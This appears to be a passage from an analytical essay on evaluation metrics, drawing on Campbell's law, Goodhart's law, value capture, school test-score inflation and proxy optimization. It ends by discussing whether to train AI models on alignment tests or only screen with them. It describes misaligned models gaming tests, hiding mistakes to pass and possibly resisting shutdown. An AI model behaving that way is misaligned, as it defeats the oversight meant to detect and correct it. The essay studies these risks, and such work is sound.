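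Laboratory instruments depend on judgement in the same way. Meters often go wrong, and Campbell observes that scientists usually discover the fault through qualitative knowledge and assumptions about what the meter should show. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues checked MASK's automatic grading, people had to read the answers and decide whether each was a lie. If Campbell is right, an honesty score depends on human judgement, but this is not a defect specific to scores for values, because measurements of length depend on judgement too.

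Campbell did not think judgement could replace measurement. He accused some critics of wanting "qualitative clairvoyance", and he doubted a plan to send five anthropologists to study a city's reformed schools for five years. The anthropologists had not seen the schools before the reform and would not study any unreformed schools for comparison, so he could not see how they would tell which changes the reform had caused. He wanted evaluators to use both judgement and measurement. When participants' considered judgements contradict the numbers, he would treat the numbers as suspect until someone understands the discrepancy.

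If three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl, by contrast, would trust the test, provided that nobody had made a mistake in giving it, and look for whatever was distorting the teachers' opinion or holding the child back. Psychologists had originally accepted intelligence tests because the scores agreed with teachers' judgements, so here too an instrument came to be trusted over the standard it was first checked against. How much trust a test deserves depends on its record. The early honesty tests for language models have a far weaker record than the thermometer, so Campbell's rule seems safer for them.

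### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

A test can have a poor record as a general measure of a construct and still provide strong evidence on particular occasions. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, that misaligned models fail a certain test 30% of the time, and that aligned models fail it 1% of the time. For 1,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
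| Misaligned | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Aligned | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

Of the 39 models that fail, 30 are misaligned, so a failure raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 77%. Of the 961 that pass, 70 are misaligned, so a pass only lowers it to about 7%. The likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of misalignment, is 0.30/0.01, or 30, for a failure and 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, for a pass.

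A developer could give a model several such tests. If the results were independent, seven passes in a row would bring the probability of misalignment just below 1%. But the results are unlikely to be independent. A misaligned model that behaves well in one test, perhaps because it misbehaves only in long conversations, will probably behave well in other tests with the same limitation, so later passes add little evidence that the model is aligned.

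This asymmetry depends on the numbers in the example. It would reverse for a test that caught 99% of misaligned models but also failed 30% of aligned ones. Passing that test would lower the probability of misalignment to about 0.2%, while failing it would raise the probability only to about 27%. Many safety tests are probably closer to the original example. A test samples a few of the situations in which a model might misbehave, so it can easily miss a fault, but a well-behaved model would seldom do something like sabotage its developer's code by accident.

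A failure is also informative even when nobody knows exactly how sensitive the test is. If the test caught only 10% of misaligned models, a failure would still raise the probability of misalignment to about 53%, and if it caught 50%, to about 85%. The rate of false alarms matters more. If aligned models failed 10% of the time rather than 1%, a failure in the original example would raise the probability only to 25%. But people can investigate a suspected false alarm by reading what the model did, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1's false statements, whereas after a pass there may be nothing unusual to read.

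These calculations required a result that occurs more often in misaligned models than in aligned ones and some way of telling clear cases of the two apart, but they did not require a formula for alignment.

Ranking models by overall goodness takes much more than finding a fault in one of them. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations one model tells 12 lies and reveals private information twice, while another tells 4 lies and reveals private information 6 times. These counts show that both models have both faults. To say which model is better, someone has to decide how many lies are as bad as one breach of privacy, which is the same weighting problem the online platform faced with its moderation policies. The ranking also depends on every fault that nobody counted, whereas an evaluator can find that a model lies without checking for any other fault.

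### Whether honesty is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell would object that none of this yet amounts to measurement. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he separates two tasks. The instrumental task is to build a procedure for estimating how much of an attribute something has. The scientific task is to show that the attribute is a quantity. According to Michell, psychologists have avoided the scientific task by adopting their own definition of measurement, usually some version of "assigning numbers according to a rule". On that definition, MASK would measure honesty simply because it has a rule for producing numbers.

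An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Geologists rank minerals by which can scratch which, and on the Mohs scale talc is 1, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10. The numbers give the order, but the step from 9 to 10 does not represent the same amount of hardness as the step from 1 to 2. Length is different because its parts add up. A two-metre rod and a one-metre rod placed end to end are as long as a three-metre rod. The mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions for this kind of structure in 1901. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, points out that this was three years before the paper on intelligence that many regard as the start of *psychometrics*, the study of psychological testing. He adds that psychometrics students typically do not learn this theory, and so lack the concepts needed to ask whether intelligence is a quantity.

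Nobody can lay two models' honesty end to end, but there is an indirect way to look for quantitative structure. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test for it using only comparisons of more and less, a method they called conjoint measurement. Suppose that how often a model lies depends on the sum of its dishonesty, d, and the pressure it is under, p. Researchers test models A, B and C and make two observations. A under medium pressure lies at least as often as B under low pressure, and B under high pressure lies at least as often as C under medium pressure:

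d(A) + p(medium) ≥ d(B) + p(low)

d(B) + p(high) ≥ d(C) + p(medium)

Adding the two lines and removing the terms that appear on both sides gives:

d(A) + p(high) ≥ d(C) + p(low)

A under high pressure must therefore lie at least as often as C under low pressure. If the researchers reliably found the opposite, they would have evidence that dishonesty and pressure are not quantities that add together. One successful check would not prove that they are, but many would give some support.

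In a review of Michell's work, the statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks that such methods make the validity of at least some measurements a scientific question, and that psychologists have conspicuously failed to investigate it. Some psychometricians answer that scientists never test such a hypothesis in isolation, and that researchers do test their statistical models, which combine it with other assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the models, but it does not settle Michell's question for any particular attribute, including honesty.

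Diagnostic use can avoid the objection because counting symptoms is different from measuring a quantity. Lies are events, so 27 lies and 13 more make 40, whatever the structure of honesty. Bayes' rule requires the probability of a result under each hypothesis, which is a fact about how often that result occurs. Similarly, a doctor can use the number of seizures a patient has had as evidence of epilepsy without assuming that epilepsy has a unit.

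Accepting this reply means giving up much of what people usually want from a score. A model that scores 90% on MASK lies on half as many items as one that scores 80%, but we can't conclude that it is half as dishonest. A rise from 70% to 80% need not be the same improvement in honesty as a rise from 80% to 90%. The average of an honesty score and a fairness score has no clear meaning. Ren and colleagues found that honesty scores tended to fall as developers used more computing power. That is a finding about rates of lying, and drawing a conclusion about honesty itself requires a further inference.

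The reply also requires judgement. In the example of the 1,000 models, every model was either aligned or misaligned. If misalignment comes in degrees, somebody has to decide which models count as misaligned, and the likelihood ratio will change with that decision. Michell's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats a safety score as an amount of safety, but it doesn't rule out using failures as evidence.

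### When readers adopt the metric as their value

A metric may also change the people who read it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one such change *value capture* (*Value Capture*, 2024). In his definition, an agent starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. The agent then encounters an explicit version of one of those values in its surroundings, usually simplified or numerical, and that version comes to dominate its reasoning unadapted. For example, two friends of Nguyen's relative bought step counters, then refused to go to the opera on a shared holiday because it involved too few steps.

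Value capture differs from an ordinary bad incentive. Nguyen draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of the *US News & World Report* law school rankings. Law schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so their administrators had to pursue a higher rank even if they still cared about something else. Many prospective students, however, seemed to adopt the ranking as their own idea of a good school. Choosing between schools with different missions had previously made students think about what they wanted from a legal career, but the rankings let them skip that.

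Nguyen's most relevant case for using a measure diagnostically involves no formal reward. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, its creators issued it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in their rank, although no money or other concrete benefit depended on it. National prestige is arguably a reward, so the example does not completely separate value capture from incentives. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) opens with a more personal case. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, recounts how Nguyen absorbed his profession's rankings of journals and departments because everyone around him talked in those terms. He became so bored with his own work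 that he nearly left philosophy.

Numbers have this influence partly because people can use them without knowing the context they came from. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, where one hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people with local knowledge could say how large one was. A distant official could administer acres much more easily, but an acre measures only the size of a field, not whether a family could live on it. Similarly, a regulator can compare a rate of lying across companies without reading any conversations, because the rate leaves out the details of each lie, including whether it mattered.

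Nguyen does not want people to stop using metrics, and he explicitly excludes two uses from value capture: treating a metric as information, and aiming at a proxy while keeping it under the control of one's fuller values. Someone who wants to feel healthier may aim at a daily step count for a few months, then check whether it is working and drop the target if their knees hurt and they feel no better. He also accepts that value capture itself is sometimes worth its drawbacks, as when a person knowingly uses a step counter to overcome laziness.

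In principle, then, Nguyen permits diagnostic use. But rules against training on a test or rewarding people for its results do not guarantee that its readers will use it only as a diagnostic. The greater danger for them is probably what Nguyen calls *application capture*, in which people still describe their values as before but use a metric alone to judge whether they have fulfilled them. A safety team might sincerely say that honesty means much more than a MASK score, but call each new model "more honest" or "less honest" based only on that score. Its members would then tend to favour whatever raised the score, even though nobody had told them to. Nguyen observes that many cases of value capture begin as harmless uses of a proxy.

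In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in Nguyen's cases but doubts that distortion alone can be the problem, since every proxy leaves out part of what people value, and proxies are still useful when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad results. That seems the right question when someone is trying to maximize a proxy. But value capture does damage even when a proxy is used only for diagnosis, because people who equate honesty with a test score have no reason to look for dishonesty that the test misses.

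A team can guard against this by regularly comparing the scores with what people conclude from reading the model's conversations, and by changing or dropping the test if the two keep diverging. Campbell similarly advised suspecting the numbers until someone can explain the disagreement. Listing the test's limitations beside the score probably won't be enough, since the Human Development Index came with a long list of its own limitations.

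## Campbell's law and how a measure fails as a goal

Governments took the Human Development Index seriously although no money depended on it. When money or jobs do depend on a number, people have a further reason to raise it any way they can. Donald Campbell described the usual result in his 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes. The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

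### Two harms

Campbell noted that his law is two laws. The first is that the indicator becomes less informative, and the second is that the work it is supposed to track gets worse.

The clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves, had both problems. Some American departments came under heavy pressure when their rate was low. Officers could raise it by waiting to record a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupted the indicator. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick also found that burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he believed they had not committed. This raised the clearance rate but gave the mildest punishments to the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

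The second harm can occur even when every figure is accurate. Soviet planners sometimes set a factory's target by the total weight of its output, and a nail factory would then make only its largest nails. If the target was the number of items, it made the smallest. Either way, the country had too many nails of the wrong size.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His most telling comparison was between votes and the census in Chicago. People trusted the census more, even though it had very few safeguards and the vote had elaborate ones, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

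A few paragraphs after stating the law, Campbell wrote that achievement tests "may well be valuable indicators of general school achievement" when teachers are teaching normally and aiming at general competence. But the tests lose that value when the scores become the goal of teaching. In Texarkana, for example, private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on a test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had been teaching the answers to particular test questions. They replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

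In Campbell's view, the same test can be good evidence in one setting and poor evidence in another. This supports using tests for diagnosis, but only partly, because his law applies to any use of an indicator in decisions, and a diagnosis that never affected a decision would be pointless.

Goodhart's law is closely related to Campbell's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). The familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later paraphrase. Goodhart's law is about a relationship between two quantities, which can collapse without anyone cheating or any work getting worse, whereas Campbell's law is about people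 with something to gain and includes damage to the work itself.

### Checking one test against another

Studies of schools have provided better evidence than Campbell's anecdotes. Most of this evidence comes from comparing the change in scores on a test with rewards or penalties attached to the change in scores on another test of the same subject that has no consequences for anyone. Both sets of scores should rise if pupils have learned more of the subject, but scores on the second test should rise much less if pupils have mostly learned the first test.

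Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) describes one of the first such studies. Daniel Koretz of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues gave pupils in several districts tests similar to the official ones, and the two sets of scores differed widely. The researchers wrote in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* that they had expected the favourable official results to be largely illusory.

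Different tests use different scales, so researchers usually divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, which measures how much pupils' scores vary. For comparison, being in a small class rather than a large one raised third graders' reading scores in Tennessee by about 0.25 standard deviations.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, applied the design to a state whose rising scores were known as the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the evaluation, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. The study compared the state results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a no-stakes test given to a sample of pupils across the country. Between 1994 and 1998, the NAEP reading scores of Texas fourth graders rose by 0.13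 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, about as much as in the rest of the country. Gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations.

Fourth-grade mathematics was a partial exception. NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43, well above the national trend, so Texas pupils probably did learn more mathematics, though gains on the state test were still much larger. The gap between white and black pupils was large and grew slightly on NAEP, but it shrank on the state test, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the NAEP gap.

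The researchers did not investigate why the tests diverged. They thought it plausible that schools had spent much class time practising for the state test, whose questions looked similar each year. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that pupils would naturally improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a generic one. That could explain part of the difference, but reading in Texas is very unlikely to differ enough from reading elsewhere to explain all of it. The racial gap is weaker evidence than it first appears, because some pupils already scored near the top of the state test and had little room to improve, which would narrow the gap artificially. But this ceiling would also hold down overall gains on the state test, making the main discrepancy harder to explain.

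Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.53. When the researchers compared school averages, the three extra tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88), but the state test had little or no correlation with them (−0.07 to 0.21). If this pattern held more widely, the state test could have been nearly useless for comparing schools, even if it still distinguished stronger pupils from weaker ones. However, all 20 schools were in one part of Texas, and the researchers were reluctant to generalize from them.

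Kentucky is an important case because it designed its test, KIRIS, around its own standards. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether such gains were real. The economist Brian Jacob, summarizing the research in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, writes that Kentucky, like Texas, gained substantially more on its own test than on NAEP.

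Kentucky teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* attributed the first gains far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Elementary teachers also moved time for mathematics and science between grades to match the subjects tested in each grade (Koretz and Barron, cited in Jacob, 2002, *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*). This change in the teaching itself is Campbell's second harm. However, the survey records what teachers believed about the gains, and neither it nor the comparison with NAEP shows exactly how much of the rise was learning.

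Jacob's own study of Chicago had the best data. In 1996–97 the city attached serious consequences to an existing test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Jacob used later pupils' backgrounds, their earlier results and the trend before the policy to predict what they would have scored without it. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. Other Midwestern cities without such a policy had no comparable rise, so the policy very probably caused the gains.

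Chicago pupils also took a state test that had no consequences for them, and their scores on it did not jump when the policy began. Jacob then compared answers to individual questions on the Iowa test from pupils who took the identical version before and after the change. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on more complex ones such as word problems. In reading, the gains were similar for every type of question but rose from 3.6 points on the first fifth of the test to 6.7 on the last fifth, apparently because pupils were trying harder for longer. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which kept many of their scores out of the official results. Gains in science and social studies were only a quarter to a half as large as those in mathematics and reading.

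Even so, Jacob does not conclude that the gains were false. The state test put more weight on problem-solving, so better computation would have raised its scores less. Pupils may also have stopped trying on the state test once everyone knew that only the Iowa test counted. Schools had faced pressure over the state test too before 1996, when it was the one whose results newspapers printed. Chicago's scores on it kept rising after the policy, but no faster than before. Jacob also argues in Education Next that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something worthwhile, even if the improvement doesn't carry over to another test. His results are better evidence that pupils learned a narrow set of skills than that they learned nothing.

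Comparing two tests is therefore an imprecise way to detect score inflation. Even real gains rarely carry over completely from one test to another, and Koretz and Hamilton (2003) conclude in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* that the method is useful only when the two trends are very far apart. Texas reading probably meets that standard, since the gains on the state test were two to three times those on NAEP and the subject is hard to redefine. Chicago is less clear. However, the pattern does not seem peculiar to one state's test. Jacob's later paper, *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

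### How honest work can spoil a measure

A test can become misleading when high scores are rewarded, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics, and pupils can solve half the problems in each. The test covers only four of the topics. Under ordinary teaching those four are a fair sample, so the average score of 50% reflects the pupils' mastery of the whole course.

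Now suppose the school's funding comes to depend on the score, and teachers can guess from past papers which four topics will appear. They move lessons to those topics. Mastery of the four rises to 70%, and mastery of the other six slips to 40%. The score has gone up by 20 points, but mastery of the whole course is now

(4 × 70 + 6 × 40) / 10 = 52%

which is a gain of only 2 points. If mastery of the other six topics had slipped to 35%, the average would be 49%, and pupils would know less mathematics than before. The score would be 70% either way.

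Each pupil's score still accurately shows what that pupil can do on the four tested topics. But people wanted to use the score to judge knowledge of all ten, which works only if the tested topics are typical of the rest, and the reward gives teachers a reason to concentrate on those four. The checks that Cronbach and Meehl recommended may show that high scores went with wide knowledge last year, when nobody had a reason to raise scores alone, but they do not show that this will hold once scores are rewarded. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) accordingly finds traditional validation methods inadequate for gains made under pressure.

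Koretz doubts that matching a test more closely to what teachers should be teaching is enough to prevent score inflation. In an interview with Education Week (2008), he pointed out that some of the worst inflation on record occurred in Kentucky, where the test followed the state's standards. Even if everything on a test is worth teaching, scores will become inflated if teachers neglect other things that matter. He also stressed that teachers can inflate scores only if they know something about this year's test, such as its content, format or style. Closer matching can make the test easier to predict.

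One dissenting article, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames inflated scores on lax test security, whatever the stakes. Security does matter, as the Texarkana contractors showed. But Texas wrote new questions every year, and schools could still prepare for them because they resembled the old ones. Locking up the papers would not have prevented that. Inflation seems to need both an opportunity, which better security reduces, and a motive, which lower stakes reduce.

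Manheim and Garrabrant sort these and other failures into four variants. In the *regressional* variant, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for measurement errors that happen to raise the score, so the winners are usually less good than they look. In the *extremal* variant, very high scores come from unusual conditions in which the metric is no longer linked to the goal, as with a model that never lies because it never answers a question. In the *causal* variant, trying to raise the metric breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher drills pupils in test technique. In the *adversarial* variant, people or systems with their own aims learn which metric counts and exploit it.

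Campbell's law belongs mainly with the adversarial variant, but the first three variants can occur without conflicting aims. The regressional variant is unavoidable with any inexact metric. If real quality and measurement error both follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is only about 10 points better than average, but is still a good choice. The other three variants can do more damage because they can lower real quality while the score rises.

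### When maximizing a proxy does harm

Neth uses a 2020 mathematical model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to ask when maximizing a proxy is worse than leaving things alone. The model describes the world as a list of features, such as how much happiness or beauty it contains. True value depends on all of these features, but the proxy depends on only some, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. Every feature uses up limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

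Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization settles at the proxy's maximum, every feature the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. For example, a proxy might include happiness but not beauty. If any beauty were left, giving up a little of it would free resources to increase happiness and raise the proxy further, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

In Neth's example, x is happiness, y is beauty and true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and together they must satisfy

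2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible outcome divides the resources equally. Then 2^x = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. Now let the proxy be x alone, and start from x = 3 and y = 3. This start leaves some resources unused, since 2³ + 2³ is only 16. Suppose the optimizer spends those first and takes resources away from beauty only when it has to:

| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | True value |
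|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Some beauty given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| More beauty given up | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but true value rises only at first and then falls to 4.25, well below where it began. The last step is the worst trade, because it gives up one unit of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

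If x and y both start at 2, the true value is only 4, and maximizing the proxy leads to a small improvement. Whether maximizing the proxy does harm therefore depends on how good things were to begin with. Even from this poorer start, stopping at x = 4 and y = 2 would have given a true value of 6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition under which optimizing a proxy becomes harmful. Neth finds the condition unsatisfactory because it guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and because it excludes any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth offers two replacements.

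*Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable outcome includes more than the minimum of at least one feature the proxy leaves out. Maximizing the proxy will then miss the best outcome. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if the present situation includes more than the minimum of some feature the proxy leaves out, and every achievable outcome with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually leave us worse off than we are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because the best outcome without beauty is worth 4.25 and the present is worth 6, but it fails at (2, 2), where the present is worth only 4.

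These conditions matter to anti-formalists because neither needs a unique scale of value. The conditions use very little of the true utility function, which looks like the sort of formula anti-formalists reject. Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, so it would still hold if we replaced the function's numbers with any others that kept the same outcomes at the top. Actual Balance requires an ordering of better and worse, but the ordering may have gaps. Someone who cannot rank a candid reply against a comforting one can still judge that a model with no kindness at all would be worse than the model we have. Actual Balance requires only that this comparison hold for every achievable version of the unkind model.

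Anti-formalists may find Actual Balance easier to accept than Minimal Balance, although Neth considers it the more demanding of the two. If values have no common scale, there may be no single best outcome, only several that no other outcome beats, and Minimal Balance is then hard to apply. A strict anti-formalist could also object that the model still assigns a number to every feature, including beauty. The proof does rely on this, but the reasoning behind it needs only that people can trade away some of what they don't measure for more of what they do measure.

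The result describes where optimization ends up if it continues all the way, but not how quickly the harm arrives. It also assumes that the optimizer has full control and that nothing else changes. Real schools never taught only to the test, and Texas pupils improved slightly on NAEP while their state scores rose sharply. That is consistent with the model, in which moderate pressure on a proxy can do some good.

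### Stopping when things get worse

If a proxy is useful at first and harmful later, the obvious plan is to use it for a while and then stop. Neth calls this "chill optimization". We choose the best proxy we can find, increase it, and watch whether things get better or worse overall. If they start getting worse, we stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. This requires only an overall sense of whether true value is rising or falling, without a measurement or formula for it. Most anti-formalists think we can make that kind of judgement.

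The plan depends on how soon the judges notice a decline. Suppose x in the example rises from 3 by 0.1 a month. True value peaks at 6.58 just before the sixth month. Judges who met monthly and could detect any change would see a slight fall in the seventh month and stop with true value at about 6.5. Judges who met once a year would first look in the twelfth month, after true value had dropped to about 4.9 and about three-quarters of the beauty was gone.

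Frequent meetings are not enough if the judges can only vaguely tell whether true value is rising or falling. If they could recognize a decline only once true value had fallen a tenth from its peak, monthly meetings would not alert them until the eleventh month. By then true value would be about 5.6, below its starting point of 6, even though they had followed the rule. The proxy would have been rising throughout, which would give them a reason to doubt their own impression.

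The school studies suggest that real delays are longer. The NAEP reading results that cast doubt on the Texas miracle were four years apart, and NAEP gives no scores for individual schools. The Chicago study needed several years of results and a set of comparison cities to separate the policy's effect from other causes. Neth also points out that things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the proxy, in which case stopping would be a mistake, and that some effects of optimization appear only after a delay.

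The choice of who judges whether a measure still works is just as important. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the Texas education commissioner was still praising the state for closing the gap between minority and majority pupils, although NAEP showed the gap widening slightly. Officials who have staked their reputations on a number are badly placed to announce that it is no longer a useful measure. Kentucky's teachers were better judges of their state's early gains. In a survey published two years before Koretz and Barron's study of whether the gains were real, they attributed them mainly to test preparation. The teachers worked under the same pressure as everyone else, but they had watched the lessons change and were answering researchers rather than defending a programme.

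Campbell also wanted to learn from the people who had exposed corrupted indicators. In Texarkana an outside evaluator exposed the problem, and in a later, similar experiment the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog. Neither's pay depended on the contractors' scores. Good judges for a stopping rule would similarly be close enough to the work to see what the proxy misses, and would lose nothing if the number fell. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, recommends restoring a role for professional judgement in school accountability, alongside several measures rather than one.

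An independent test can support the judges, as NAEP did in Texas, and held-out tests serve a similar purpose for AI models. But a second test remains a useful check only while nobody has much to gain from raising scores on it. If officials began to close schools over their NAEP results, teachers would prepare students for NAEP too.

The stopping rule also assumes that people can stop optimizing. Neth points out that institutions may have legal reasons to continue, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization set beforehand, because loss of control would be irreversible. This argument assumes that strong optimization makes capable systems resist correction, which is disputed.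 Even without that assumption, a rule that waits for things to get worse is a poor safeguard against any harm that people could not undo after noticing it. Such a rule is reasonable for a school test, where next year's teachers can restore the neglected topics.

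## Training on a test compared with screening by it

Instead of training on a test and trying to stop before that spoils it, a developer could use the test only to screen finished models. Screening still favours models that score well, but a thought experiment that alignment researchers debated in 2025 suggests that its effect on the test is not just a slower version of training's.

### One good idea in ten

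Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to game, because a tiny adjustment to a misaligned model that fails would make it pass without making it aligned.

To screen, the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it once at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks another idea. Out of 1,000 models made this way, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%.

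Now suppose the developer penalizes failing the test during training. This pushes every failing model towards passing, and the easiest way for a misaligned model to pass is to game the test while staying misaligned. If all the misaligned models do this, nearly every model passes but only about one in ten is aligned. The 50% follows from the stated numbers by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about what training would do.

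Supporters of the argument illustrate the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers on a street corner and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster saying that he is round the next corner with a million pounds for anyone who can say the phrase in French. He uses the same test as Alice, but people who read the poster can look up the translation before they reach him, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

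Screening helps little when a developer has poor ideas and a poor test. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance, as the argument's supporters concede. Several tests would help if they failed independently. Two such tests, each as good as the one in the first example, would raise the chance from 10% to 90%. Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a real safety test, so either case could be closer to the truth.

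### When training on the test does better

One reply on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, accepted the arithmetic but denied that screening is always better. Write A for "the model is aligned" and T for "it passes the test". For any method of training, m:

odds(A | T, m) = odds(A | m) × P(T | A, m) / P(T | not A, m)

This is Bayes' rule again, except that the base rate odds(A | m) and the test's likelihood ratio both depend on m. The argument for screening accounts for how training on the test damages the likelihood ratio, but it assumes that the base rate stays at 10%.

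Suppose training on the test raises the base rate to 60% and makes every model pass. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, so passing no longer provides evidence of alignment. But 60% of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 50% under screening, and the developer doesn't have to discard any models.

Training on a test could make misaligned models less common, even if those that remain can pass it easily. This could happen if the test is hard to fake early in training and easy to fake later. A weak model might be unable to give convincing false answers about its aims. If a developer rewards good answers at that stage, the easiest way for the model to earn the reward may be to have good aims, and those aims might persist as it becomes more capable. Whether early aims do persist is an open question.

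Training on a test may not lead a model to game it, even when gaming takes only a small adjustment. Training also rewards many other things. If those other rewards strongly favour behaviour that fails the test, a small penalty for failing may change very little.

Training on a test can also make passing it evidence of misalignment. Suppose a developer rewards models for confessing few mistakes. An aligned model that still makes some mistakes will admit them and lose reward, while a misaligned model can hide its mistakes. If 60% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned models then pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, so a pass makes misalignment more likely.

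The reply shows that neither method is always better. But a developer who trained on the test in the 60% example would need some other test to know whether the training had worked, because every model passes whether the base rate has risen to 60% or stayed at 10%. And training on the test beats screening here only if it raises the base rate at least fivefold.

### Related ideas and discarded models

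In the thought experiment, each idea is an independent draw with a 10% chance of success. Real ideas come from people who read the same papers and share assumptions, so their ideas may tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 20% of the ideas work, or very hard, so that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a passing model in either case. That model has a 69% chance of being aligned if alignment is fairly easy and no chance if it is very hard, so its overall chance is about 35% rather than 50%.

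The number of failures before a pass also matters. In this example, 26% of models pass if alignment is fairly easy and 10% pass if it is very hard, so a long run of failures suggests that alignment is very hard. A model that passed after ten others had failed would have only about a 19% chance of being aligned. A developer who reports the pass without the ten failures leaves out much of the evidence.

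Screening is also expensive. In the original example, 18% of models pass (90 aligned and 90 misaligned out of 1,000), so a developer needs about 5.6 training runs on average for each pass. In the reply's hypothetical, each run costs $10 billion and the company will discard only a few models before it gives up on the method. With a budget of three runs, there is a 55% chance (0.82³) that no model passes. The company would then have to release nothing or release a model that had failed. Only 10 of the 820 failing models in the example are aligned, so a failing model has about a 1% chance of being aligned.

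A company that can afford only one training run will probably release whatever it produces, so it might reasonably care more about the base rate than about the quality of the test. That is a reason to use the test in training, but also a good reason not to let such a company build a dangerous model.

### How much pressure selection applies

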